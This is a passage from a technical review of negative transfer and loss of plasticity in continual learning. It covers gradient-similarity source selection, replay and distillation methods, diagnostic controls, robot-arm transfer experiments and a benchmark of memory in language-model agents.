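| Source | C-STANCE | FOMC | ScienceQA | NumGLUE-cm | NumGLUE-ds |
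|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | – | −0.18 | +0.19 | −0.01 | −0.69 |
| FOMC | −0.07 | – | −0.09 | +0.14 | −0.27 |
| MeetingBank | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.12 | −0.26 | −0.53 |
| Py150 | −0.03 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| ScienceQA | −0.04 | −0.09 | – | +0.26 | −0.47 |
| NumGLUE-cm | +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 | – | −0.88 |
| NumGLUE-ds | +0.01 | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.20 | – |
| 20Minuten | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.27 | −0.16 | 0.00 |

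In ten of the 56 pairs, the source harmed the target, which was always C-STANCE, ScienceQA or NumGLUE-cm. The three targets missing from the table, which involve writing text or code, benefited from every source.

These results would be hard to guess from the task descriptions. Summarising meetings helped NumGLUE-cm the most, even more than the other arithmetic task did. Science questions did the most harm, though they might seem closer to arithmetic. The effect also depends on direction. ScienceQA raised the loss on NumGLUE-cm by 0.26, while NumGLUE-cm slightly lowered the loss on ScienceQA.

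### Comparing the directions of gradients

To predict the best source without training, Meng and colleagues calculate a gradient signature for each task. They run $m = 10$ small batches of its examples through the model and average the gradients:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^{m}\nabla_B\mathcal{L}(b)\Big|_{(A_0,B_0)}, \qquad \text{score}(j,t) = \frac{g_j\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_j\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

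$A_0$ and $B_0$ are the adapter's starting weights, which are the same for every task. Because $B_0$ is zero, changing $A$ has no effect at first, so the gradient for $B$ contains all the information about how the task would initially change the adapter. The score is the cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients. Calculating all eight signatures takes about 30 seconds with the small model.

Suppose $B$ has only two weights, and the new task's gradient is $(3, 4)$. A contracts task has the gradient $(4, 3)$ and a medical task has $(5, -12)$. The cosines with the new task are

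$$\frac{3\cdot4+4\cdot3}{5\cdot5} = 0.96 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3\cdot5-4\cdot12}{5\cdot13} \approx -0.51$$

A training step of length 0.01 on contracts would lower the new task's loss by about $0.01 \times 5 \times 0.96 = 0.048$. A step of the same length on the medical task would raise that loss by about 0.025, so the signature would select contracts.

Squaring the gradients, as Task2Vec does, removes their signs. The vectors become $(9, 16)$ for the new task, $(16, 9)$ for contracts and $(25, 144)$ for medicine. The new task's cosine similarity is then 0.85 with contracts and 0.94 with medicine, so the harmful source, medicine, looks better.

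Meng and colleagues tested this reasoning by taking one step on a target task, then a step of equal size on a source task, and measuring the loss on new target examples. The second step lowered the loss by 0.30 for the sources with signatures most similar to the target's, 0.12 for those in the middle and 0.02 for the least similar. A second step on the target itself lowered it by 1.08. The signature predicts the effect of a single step near the start of training.

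It was less reliable at picking the best source for a full training run, though it did better than the other estimates they tried.

| What the estimate compares | Times it chose the best source |
|---|---|
| Average inputs | 1 of 8 |
| Distributions of features | 2 of 8 |
| Distributions of features and labels | 0 of 8 |
| Gradient sizes | 1 of 8 |
| Gradient directions in the last four blocks | 3 of 8 |
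| Gradient directions throughout the model | 4 of 8 |

Random guessing would be right about once in eight tasks, and at least four times in only about 2% of such tests. But Meng and colleagues tried seven estimates, including a variant of the signature that also scored four. If the seven were independent, the chance that at least one would score at least four by luck would be roughly 12%.

The signature never selected a harmful source for any of the eight tasks. It selected the best source for four of the five targets in the table and the second best for the fifth, and every second-best source in the table also helped. This is encouraging, but random selection would also avoid harm on all eight tasks about 13% of the time.

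Using the same source for every task would also have done well. NumGLUE-cm, used as the source for all seven other tasks, achieves 84% of the total reduction in loss that would come from using the best source for each. It harms only one task, where it raises loss by 0.01. Identifying NumGLUE-cm as such a good source requires the matrix, but a new estimate should still beat a simple rule like this on other tasks.

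Comparing input distributions can work better for other tasks. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) predicts how things will move, and compares datasets by the distance between their distributions. Its rule chose one of the three best sources for 83.3% of targets, although its choices ranked only third on average. These datasets all pose the same kind of prediction problem, so input differences probably matter more than they do between arithmetic and opinion tasks.

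### Replaying the most promising sources

Meng and colleagues built a training method, Transfer-Selective Replay, on the signature. After each task, it stores the signature, 100 examples and a copy of the adapter. When a new task arrives, it compares the signatures and gives old task $j$ the replay probability

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\cos(g_j,g_t)/0.1}}{\sum_i e^{\cos(g_i,g_t)/0.1}}$$

During training, the method draws about half of the batches from old tasks. It chooses old tasks with cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 with probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%, respectively. It also uses distillation from a stored adapter.

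The table compares this method with uniform replay, which draws equally on all old tasks. Each new task has 50 training examples.

| Tasks and model | New-task accuracy, uniform | New-task accuracy, selected | Final accuracy, uniform | Final accuracy, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, Qwen 0.5B | 0.427 | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.475 |
| TRACE, Qwen 7B | 0.662 | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.684 |
| NumGLUE, Qwen 0.5B | 0.314 | 0.330 | 0.336 | 0.353 |
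| NumGLUE, Qwen 7B | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.578 | 0.588 |
| TRACE, Llama 1B | 0.470 | 0.481 | 0.494 | 0.519 |
| TRACE, Gemma 1B | 0.337 | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.381 |

Selected replay performed better every time, but its advantage on new tasks was only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, while repeated runs varied by 1.1 to 2.4 points. The advantage in final accuracy was usually larger, so much of the improvement seems to come from remembering old tasks. The comparison also lacks a baseline trained from scratch.

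Spreading replay over several sources was safer than replaying only the source ranked highest by its signature. On TRACE with the smallest model, replaying only the top source gave a final accuracy of 0.439, lower than uniform replay. On NumGLUE, where all eight tasks involve arithmetic, the signatures were too similar to tell the sources apart well.

The method also cannot reject every source. The probabilities depend only on the differences between cosines, so cosines of −0.3, −0.4 and −0.6 would produce the same replay as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) allows a learner that works from recorded decisions to reject them all. With the smallest amount of target data, its method rejected all sources or found none to propose in ten of 30 simulated runs. As the target data increased, the share of runs in which it chose both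 of the most useful sources rose from 13.3% to 90%, and it selected no harmful source at the two largest sizes. Choosing well therefore required target data, which is scarce when a source would be most valuable.

Meng and colleagues also measured what distillation contributes. On the series of 15 tasks, average accuracy was 0.584 without distillation, 0.724 when the model imitated the stored adapter from the most similar task, and 0.715 when it imitated either a randomly chosen adapter or the one with the lowest error on each batch. Attempts to make the model copy more of what was specific to a stored adapter lowered accuracy.

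These results are the evidence for their view that distillation only steadies training. But imitating the original model, which had learned none of the tasks, gave only 0.659. The stored adapters must therefore contribute something useful, even if it hardly matters which one the model imitates.

### Warning signs during training

Once training has begun, researchers can also look for gradient conflict, which is a negative cosine between two tasks' gradients. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) estimates how each step on one task changes the loss on another, then averages the estimates over training. The averages vary little between runs but, according to the paper, may not match the size of the eventual gain.

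Conflict between gradients can predict quite well how much harm a single update will do. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) studies language models that update their weights on text they have just generated. It measures the cosine similarity between the gradient for that text and the gradient for the next real passage. In four experiments, the correlation between this similarity and the harm from keeping the update ranged from −0.50 to −0.79, so updates with stronger conflict tended to do more harm.

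*Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhang and Cheng, 2026) used gradients to predict which molecular properties a network should learn together. Requiring a gradient cosine of at least 0.10 avoided 77% of harmful pairs and kept 85% of helpful ones. In a separate test, gradients stopped reflecting how the properties were related when fewer than about 30% of the molecules appeared in both datasets.

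Their argument that gradients from entirely separate examples carry no information about how tasks are related seems too strong. The average gradient over enough examples reflects the task as well as the sample, and the TRACE signatures had some success with separate datasets. But such datasets also differ in style and subject matter, which may be one reason the signatures missed half of the best sources.

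Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, used gradient directions to decide which tasks to train separately. They calculated gradients for 136 image-and-language tasks from the same starting weights, put conflicting tasks into separate groups, trained a copy of the model on each group and averaged the copies' weights. The resulting model averaged 57.0 across eight benchmarks, compared with 54.3 for a model trained on all the tasks together. Some of the gain may come from averaging the weights, which kept the final model closer to its starting weights.

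The average cosine between two gradients can hide conflicts, but a count of conflicts means little without their size. In *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026), a video model trained on its main objective and an additional one for tracking points. The two objectives' gradients conflicted, meaning their cosine was negative, in 41% to 58% of late training steps, although the average cosine was almost exactly zero. That rate alone is weak evidence of interference, because two unrelated gradients in a space with millions of weights would also have a slightly negative cosine about half the time.

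Conflict can also be confined to part of a model. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a language model by trial and error on code, mathematics, general questions and creative writing in turn. Its mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 57.66 over the last two stages. When they trained on all four together, the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and general questions stayed near zero, even though the two tasks consistently conflicted in some parts of the model and agreed in others.

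This example concerns forgetting, where gradients have a particular weakness. If later training changes the weights by $\delta$, the loss on a task changes by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $g$ is the task's gradient and $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves. A well-trained task has almost no gradient left, but moving in a steep direction can still raise the loss a great deal. A new task usually has a large gradient, which makes the cosine more informative. Meng and colleagues' one-step test likewise became less useful once the model had nearly fitted its 50 examples.

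Separate adapters don't rule out conflict either. *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a model on code and biomedical text. The router sent the two kinds of text to almost entirely different parts of the model, but the model still predicted code less accurately than after training on code alone. The paper traces the harm to conflicting updates inside the adapters.

A short trial run can reveal problems that gradients at the start do not. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts a language model's score after fine-tuning from properties of the dataset and the first 100 training steps. The signals include how fast the loss falls and how consistent the gradients are. On 370 new runs, 95.1% of predictions were within 3 percentage points of the final score. However, the predictor had learned from hundreds of completed runs. It also doesn't predict the effect of an earlier task,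 so detecting negative transfer would require comparing predictions made with and without the source.

Early progress in training can also be misleading. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the students that learned the second task fastest at first often got stuck later. Meng and colleagues' models had an early lead when they started from an old adapter, so a check at that point would have favoured a method that brought no lasting benefit.

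## How is negative transfer told apart from other failures?

Suppose a robot arm has learned to sweep a puck into a hole and then fails to learn to push one past a wall. This is negative transfer if what it learned from sweeping interferes with learning to push. But the network may also have trained for so long that it now learns everything badly, or a penalty that protects the sweeping skill may be keeping its weights from changing enough. The network may be too small for both tasks. The random starting weights or the order of the tasks may have been unfavorable. Or the robot may be learning normally and look bad only because someone spent longer tuning the baseline trained from scratch.

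Loss of plasticity is the hardest of these failures to tell apart from negative transfer, because either can occur in a network that has no regularization penalty, has spare capacity and is compared against a fair baseline.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the main demonstration of loss of plasticity in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. Each task was to tell apart two classes drawn at random from ImageNet, such as cats and houses. Each network trained on thousands of these tasks in sequence, with 1,200 pictures per task and its readout reset for each one. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Because the pairs were random, later tasks were no harder on average than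 early ones, and the decline can't be attributed to any particular earlier task.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of object from CIFAR-100, then ten, and so on up to 100. All the old pictures stayed in the training set, so forgetting was not an issue. At each stage, they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and ended 5% less accurate. Earlier learning can evidently help a network that is also losing plasticity, and a single score shows only the net effect.

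Plasticity can disappear even when the task never changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor with constant friction, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for learning by trial and error. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode.

Continual backpropagation, a remedy for loss of plasticity, keeps resetting the units that contribute least to the next layer. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so adding it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The method removed the loss of plasticity in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

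Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found a similar decline in language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting word embeddings. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) per turn. After each cycle, a copy trained on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation. All but the two smallest models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, and then got worse. The decline began after roughly

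$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

turns, where $P$ is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but that is an extrapolation. The changes were also small, and the comparison was with each model's own performance after one cycle. A model in decline might still learn Vietnamese better than an untrained one.

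### Dormant units, feature rank and curvature

A unit is dormant, or dead, if its output is zero or nearly zero for every input. When the output is exactly zero, training can't change the weights that feed the unit. In Dohare and colleagues' experiment with 800 versions of permuted MNIST, up to a quarter of the units died.

The units that remain active may still duplicate each other. The effective rank of the features measures how many independent directions they really use:

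$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the features' total strength that lies in direction $k$. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Curvature describes how the error responds when the weights move. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, analyse a simplified network in which the new task's error splits into independent parts. After $K$ training steps of size $\eta$, the fraction of a part that remains is

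$$(1-\eta\lambda)^K$$

where $\lambda$ is the curvature for that part. With 1,000 steps, almost nothing remains if $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, but 90% remains if it is 0.0001. Prakash and colleagues find that long training flattens most directions, so more and more of each new task's error lies where training can hardly reduce it.

Weights also tend to grow during training, which makes each step smaller relative to them. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, raising the relative step size can restore much of the network's ability to learn new features.

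None of these indicators is reliable enough for a diagnosis. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (2023), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues trained 128 agents on simple tasks. They measured plasticity directly by training copies of each network for 2,000 steps on random targets, which no earlier task could have prepared them for, and recording the remaining error. Dormant units, feature rank, weight size and weight rank each correlated positively with plasticity in some settings and negatively in others. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that their 12-million-weight model kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese even after its share of dormant units stopped rising.

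Lyle and colleagues also identified a failure that comes from the optimizer instead of the network. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides a recent average of the gradients by a measure of their usual size, which it updates more slowly. When the task changes abruptly, the gradients grow suddenly while this measure is still small, so Adam takes huge steps that can kill most of the units. This failure could easily be mistaken for negative transfer, but adjusting two of Adam's settings prevented it.

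### The robot that could not learn to push

The sweeping robot in the opening example comes from Ahn and colleagues. They trained a simulated arm on three tasks in sequence, sweep-into, push-wall and window-close, for 3 million steps each. They used plain fine-tuning, so no penalty protected the old skills. Starting from scratch, the robot could learn both push-wall and window-close with either PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC). After sweep-into, it completely failed to learn push-wall with either algorithm. It then learned window-close much more successfully, which would be surprising if its network had lost the ability to learn.

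The indicators were mixed during the push-wall task. Many units were dormant and the feature rank was low, which suggests lost plasticity. But the curvature rank was high and the weights were still changing a good deal, which suggests plasticity was retained.

Ahn and colleagues then tried four remedies for loss of plasticity. ReDo resets dormant units, and InFeR preserves the feature rank. CReLU passes on both the positive and the negative part of each unit's input, so a unit can't easily become inactive. Wasserstein regularization keeps the weights distributed roughly as they were at random initialization. With each remedy, the robot's success at push-wall stayed far below what it achieved when it learned the task from scratch.

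Still, the success at window-close does not rule out a damaged network, because such a network may be able to learn window-close but not push-wall. A better test is to change what the network learns before push-wall.

Ahn and colleagues ran a similar, larger experiment. They selected 24 tasks that the robot could learn from scratch and sorted them by name into eight groups, such as Push, Sweep and Plate. They tested 39 pairs of groups with ten random seeds and two algorithms, for a total of 780 runs. In each run, the robot trained on a task from one group and then on a task from the other, again for 3 million steps each.

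With SAC, tasks in the Plate group rarely harmed later tasks or were harmed by earlier ones. Push tasks did little harm to later tasks but were often harmed when they came second. Sweep tasks often caused harm and were often harmed themselves. Negative transfer was generally worse with PPO than with SAC. All the first tasks had the same length, so the amount of earlier training can't explain these differences. Ahn and colleagues also found frequent negative transfer in a second collection of simulated robots.

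These results are hard to reconcile with the transplant experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, where carrying over the critic, the actor and the old policy's exploration did harm in only one of 100 pairs. Both studies used SAC and the same family of robot tasks, but Wołczyk and colleagues used networks with four hidden layers instead of two, trained for 1 million steps per task instead of 3 million, and measured the area between learning curves instead of final success. Any of these differences could matter, so the harm that Ahn and colleagues found may depend on details of the network as well as on the tasks.

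### Learning afresh and storing the result

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, Reset & Distill, uses one actor for learning and another for remembering. The online actor and its critic start each task with random weights. Once they have learned the task, the trained actor produces up to a million examples of what it does in different situations. The offline actor learns to imitate these, along with 10,000 stored examples from each earlier task. It minimises

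$$\sum_{\text{new}} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\tau^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{off}}\right) + \sum_{\text{old}} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{off}}\,\|\,\pi_k^*\right)$$

$\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the offline actor's action probabilities, $\pi_\tau^*$ is those of the actor that has just learned task $\tau$, and $\pi_k^*$ is those stored from an earlier task $k$. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The method then resets the online networks for the next task.

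The table shows results for two sequences of eight tasks. Ahn and colleagues built the easy sequence from task pairs that had shown no harm, and the hard sequence mostly from pairs that had shown harm. Transfer is the success rate right after learning a task, minus the success rate when the task is learned from scratch. ClonEx prevents forgetting by making the robot imitate its old actions on stored examples.

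| Method | Easy, SAC | Hard, SAC | Easy, PPO | Hard, PPO | Forgetting (hard, SAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| EWC | −0.07 | −0.46 | −0.54 | −0.68 | 0.51 |
| ClonEx | −0.06 | −0.51 | −0.43 | −0.61 | 0.00 |
| ClonEx with CReLU | −0.20 | −0.56 | −0.33 | −0.61 | 0.07 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.08 | −0.46 | 0.00 |
| Reset & Distill | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0.01 |

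(With PPO, the ClonEx rows use only its imitation of old actions.)

ClonEx remembered the hard sequence almost perfectly but still did as badly on new tasks as fine-tuning, so better memory alone didn't help. Reset & Distill scores close to zero on transfer largely because its online actor is trained from scratch. The table mainly shows that very little is lost when the offline actor copies what the online actor learned.

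The most informative experiment compares four versions of Progress & Compress on the three original tasks. Ahn and colleagues either reset the active column or kept its weights, and either kept or removed the side connections that supply it with old features. Only the version with a reset and no side connections learned push-wall. A reset column still had difficulty when it received features learned from sweeping, and loss of plasticity in the column can't explain this because its weights were new. The side connections might hinder learning whatever features they carry, though. A frozen column of random features, like the one Rusu and colleagues used as a control, would test this.

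Reset & Distill gives up any help that old tasks could have offered, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a robot that has learned to open one kind of door has to learn the next kind from scratch. Their results can't show how much help is lost, because they chose tasks that the robot learns almost perfectly from scratch and measured only final success. Earlier learning could hardly have improved that score, but it might have saved many training steps. Selective methods such as FAME are designed to avoid this loss by resetting only when old knowledge looks unhelpful.

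### Running the controls

The first control is the same learner trained from scratch, with the same budget for the new task and equally careful tuning. The difference in final error between the two learners is the negative transfer gap. If the experienced learner does worse, the researcher can repeat the sequence with any retention penalty switched off. In *Continual World*, transfer was negative with EWC but positive with plain fine-tuning, so the penalty caused the negative transfer.

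Next, the researcher replaces the earlier task with others of the same length. If only one of them makes the new task hard to learn, something about that task is responsible, though not necessarily the knowledge it taught. Shuffling that task's labels helps to test this, because the learner still sees the same pictures for the same time, but the labels no longer match them. If the new task becomes easy to learn again, the original labels caused the difficulty.

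If the trouble remains in the shuffled-label control, the result is ambiguous, because memorising random labels can itself damage a network. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained networks on random labels for CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly replaced some or all of them. Replacing all the labels at once quickly reduced plasticity, while replacing 1% at a time did little harm. The shuffled labels in a control should therefore stay fixed. For a fully connected network, a gentler alternative is to rearrange the pixels of every old-task image in the same way. The old task stays just as easy to learn, but its features no longer fit the new one.

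The new task can also serve as a control. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) first rewards copies of a language model for a particular sequence of answers, then trains them, with new answer symbols, towards either the same sequence or its reverse. If a copy learns the reverse sequence faster than a comparison copy does, the faster learning can't be simply a matter of relearning the practised sequence.

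Each comparison needs several seeds. Fine-tuning on the easy sequence with SAC had an average transfer of −0.096 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.093. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to −0.03, so the harm is probably real. With three seeds and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from about −0.33 to +0.14, which is too wide to tell harm from help. The order of tasks also needs to vary, since an effect found in one order may not occur in another.

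| Pattern | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The deficit disappears when both learners get equal tuning | Unfair baseline |
| It disappears when the retention penalty is off | The penalty |
| It disappears when only the optimizer's statistics are reset | Stale optimizer |
| The network learns each task alone but not both mixed together, and a larger one learns both | Too small a network |
| It follows every earlier task of the same length, and the network also learns random targets badly | Loss of plasticity |
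| It follows one earlier task but not others, and disappears when that task's labels are shuffled | Harmful content |
| It follows one earlier task, even with shuffled labels | Damage from that task's inputs or training, or from memorising random labels |
| The confidence interval includes zero | Possibly chance, so more seeds are needed |
| It appears in some task orders only | An order effect, to be traced with the controls above |

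Several causes can be present at once, so a control may remove only part of the deficit. A successful remedy is weaker evidence than a control. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) reports that replay eliminated loss of plasticity in several tasks when a transformer processed the stored examples. But replay also preserves old knowledge, so an improvement doesn't show whether the problem was loss of plasticity or forgetting.

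Some of these controls can't be run on a large pretrained model. As *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* points out, people who fine-tune such a model usually can't get its pretraining data, so they can't shuffle the labels or substitute another source.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how far elimination can narrow down the cause of a failure. Agents learned ten successive sets of tasks in a grid world, where they had to combine objects in the right order. With 16 layouts and 16 task structures per set, final success rose from 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from about 0.77 to 0.81. Continual backpropagation, replay, separate readouts, larger networks and a transformer each failed to restore the larger improvement, but Seth and colleagues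 didn't test them in combination.

This plateau doesn't look like negative transfer either. A fresh network scores 0.77 on the first set, so if the sets are equally hard, the experienced agent was still slightly ahead of a fresh one on the tenth. Its success on the first set had also risen to 0.93 without further practice. Seth and colleagues suggest that the agent kept improving on what the sets had in common but stopped adapting to what was particular to each.

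When a learner has trained on several earlier tasks, a researcher may also want to know which one mattered. *SPIRE* (2026) stores a robot's skills separately, so a researcher can rewind one skill to an earlier state without changing the others. Rewinding two compatible skills lowered early performance on a new task by 0.24 to 0.46, depending on how the robot was controlled, and each skill mattered on its own. A third, incompatible skill had contributed nothing. If a skill were harmful, rewinding it should raise performance.

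### Are they the same phenomenon?

Some definitions imply that negative transfer is just loss of plasticity after a particular task. Lyle and colleagues say that a network has lost plasticity if it can't reduce its error as effectively as a randomly initialised one, a definition that would include the failure at push-wall. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* likewise treats worse performance after pretraining as an example of loss of plasticity.

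An experiment also supports the objection. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to produce random numbers in response to MNIST images, with a constant added to every target. They then gave the networks new random targets. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks learned the new targets, whether or not these included the same constant. So the damage depended on the earlier task even though that task contained no knowledge that could be wrongly applied to the new one. This weakens Ahn and colleagues' argument that dependence on the earlier task is a sign of negative transfer.

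Loss of plasticity also depends on the sequence of tasks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks keep their plasticity longer when tasks change gradually. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a language model strengthens the readout in directions that the current task uses and weakens directions that other tasks need. The resulting loss of plasticity was small, but it depended on which tasks the model had learned.

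Some learners show negative transfer without losing plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that linear networks, even deep ones, don't lose plasticity. But a linear learner can suffer negative transfer when it starts from the solution to a slightly related task. The coding agents studied by Wu and colleagues are a clearer case, since outdated notes and scripts misled them while their weights never changed.

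Loss of plasticity can also occur without a change of task, as it did with Dohare and colleagues' walking robot. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found it in small language models trained on all eight languages mixed together. Their main experiment showed both transfer and loss of plasticity. Models learned Vietnamese better just after English than just after Japanese, and these differences often hid the slow decline in plasticity. To measure the decline, the researchers had to test only after languages that helped about equally.

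The formula from Prakash and colleagues suggests how loss of plasticity and negative transfer are related. Both come from the weights left by earlier training. In loss of plasticity, few directions are still easy to train, which hurts performance on almost any new task. The failure is closer to negative transfer when a particular task starts with a large error or needs changes in the directions that happen to be flat.

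A comparison of four pairs of tasks can separate them. Let $d(A,X)$ be the score on new task $X$ after earlier task $A$, minus the score from scratch. With a second earlier task $B$ and a second new task $Y$, the researcher calculates

$$I = d(A,X) - d(A,Y) - d(B,X) + d(B,Y)$$

Suppose $A$ lowers every later score by 0.3, and $X$ is a fragile task that loses 0.2 after any earlier training. The four differences are −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and 0, so $I$ is zero and the combination of $A$ and $X$ needs no separate explanation. If $d(A,X)$ were −0.9 instead, $I$ would be −0.4, which suggests a conflict between those two tasks. This test has the same weakness as the window-close result, because $Y$ must be hard enough to reveal a damaged network.

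Ahn and colleagues' experiments with PPO probably involved both negative transfer and lost plasticity. The performance of Dohare and colleagues' robot, also trained with PPO, collapsed after about 3 million steps. Ahn and colleagues trained on each task for that long, so plasticity could have suffered by the end of the first task. InFeR, a remedy for lost plasticity, reduced the deficit on the easy sequence from 0.43 to 0.08, though CReLU, another remedy, reduced it only to 0.33. On the hard sequence, built mostly from pairs of tasks known to conflict, InFeR reduced the deficit only from 0.61 to 0.46, a difference that could be due to chance.

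## Do language-model agents reuse what they have learned?

A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed between tasks, so running the same agent without its earlier experience gives a fair baseline. Researchers call the run with that experience stateful and the run without it stateless.

### How an agent remembers without changing its weights

Engineers call the software around a model its harness. It runs the model's tools, assembles its prompt and stores files between jobs. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, treats the harness as a place where abilities can build up, alongside the weights. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning in an agent with fixed weights as

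$$(\theta, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights, $s_n$ for what the harness has stored so far, and $e_n$ for the new experience. Consolidation happens in the update rule $U$, and agents differ mainly in that rule.

The simplest rule adds the full record of each job to the prompt. This loses nothing until the record outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. But the model has to process the whole record again for every new job. If each of 40 jobs adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 820,000 tokens in total, compared with 40,000 if it starts fresh each time. Providers reduce this repeated processing by caching text that the model has already processed.

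An agent can instead keep notes, which it rewrites as it works. Consolidation then means deciding what to write down, and the agent loses whatever it leaves out. With retrieved memories, software extracts short statements from each job, stores them, and later looks up those that seem most relevant. This lookup can miss a useful memory. A skill file contains instructions or a script for a type of job, so consolidation means turning records of particular jobs into a general procedure. Many coding agents also use compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

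### Six tasks with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses six series of problems to test whether agents improve with experience. The problems in each series share a hidden structure that the agent can discover only by working on them. For example, one series uses a database with obscure column names, so general knowledge of databases isn't enough. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that earlier problems taught something useful for later ones.

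To measure learning, Asawa and colleagues compare the agent's average reward in stateful runs, $\bar r^{\,sf}$, with its average in stateless runs, $\bar r^{\,sl}$, and divide the difference by the remaining headroom:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,sf}-\bar r^{\,sl}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\,sl}}$$

On a task where a perfect score is 1, an agent that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it has a gain of 25%. The formula has the same form as in *Continual World*, but uses average rewards instead of areas under learning curves.

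The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, averaged a gain of 25.4%. The gains for each task below are calculated from the published totals.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates shared by groups of products and shops | 71% |
| Querying a database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean | 25% |
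| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two code repositories | 19 | Where the main code and tests are | 23% |
| Estimating survival from medical studies | 20 | Which patient traits predict survival | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | 3% |

Nearly half of the average gain comes from the sales task, and without it the average would be 16%. Each year, the agent sees the past year's sales from one of three shops but has to forecast sales for all three. A stateful agent builds up data from every shop, which a stateless one never sees together. This is a real benefit of memory, but it comes mostly from keeping data.

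### Plain history against purpose-built memory

The next table gives the June 2026 results for all twelve systems. "Reward" is the agent's improvement over GPT-5.4 without memory, as a share of the possible improvement. Mem0 retrieves the ten memories that seem most relevant, and ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons that it updates after each problem.

| Model | Memory | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost per run |
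|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 | $38.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full history | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 | $49.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 | $31.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 | $7.6 |
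| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
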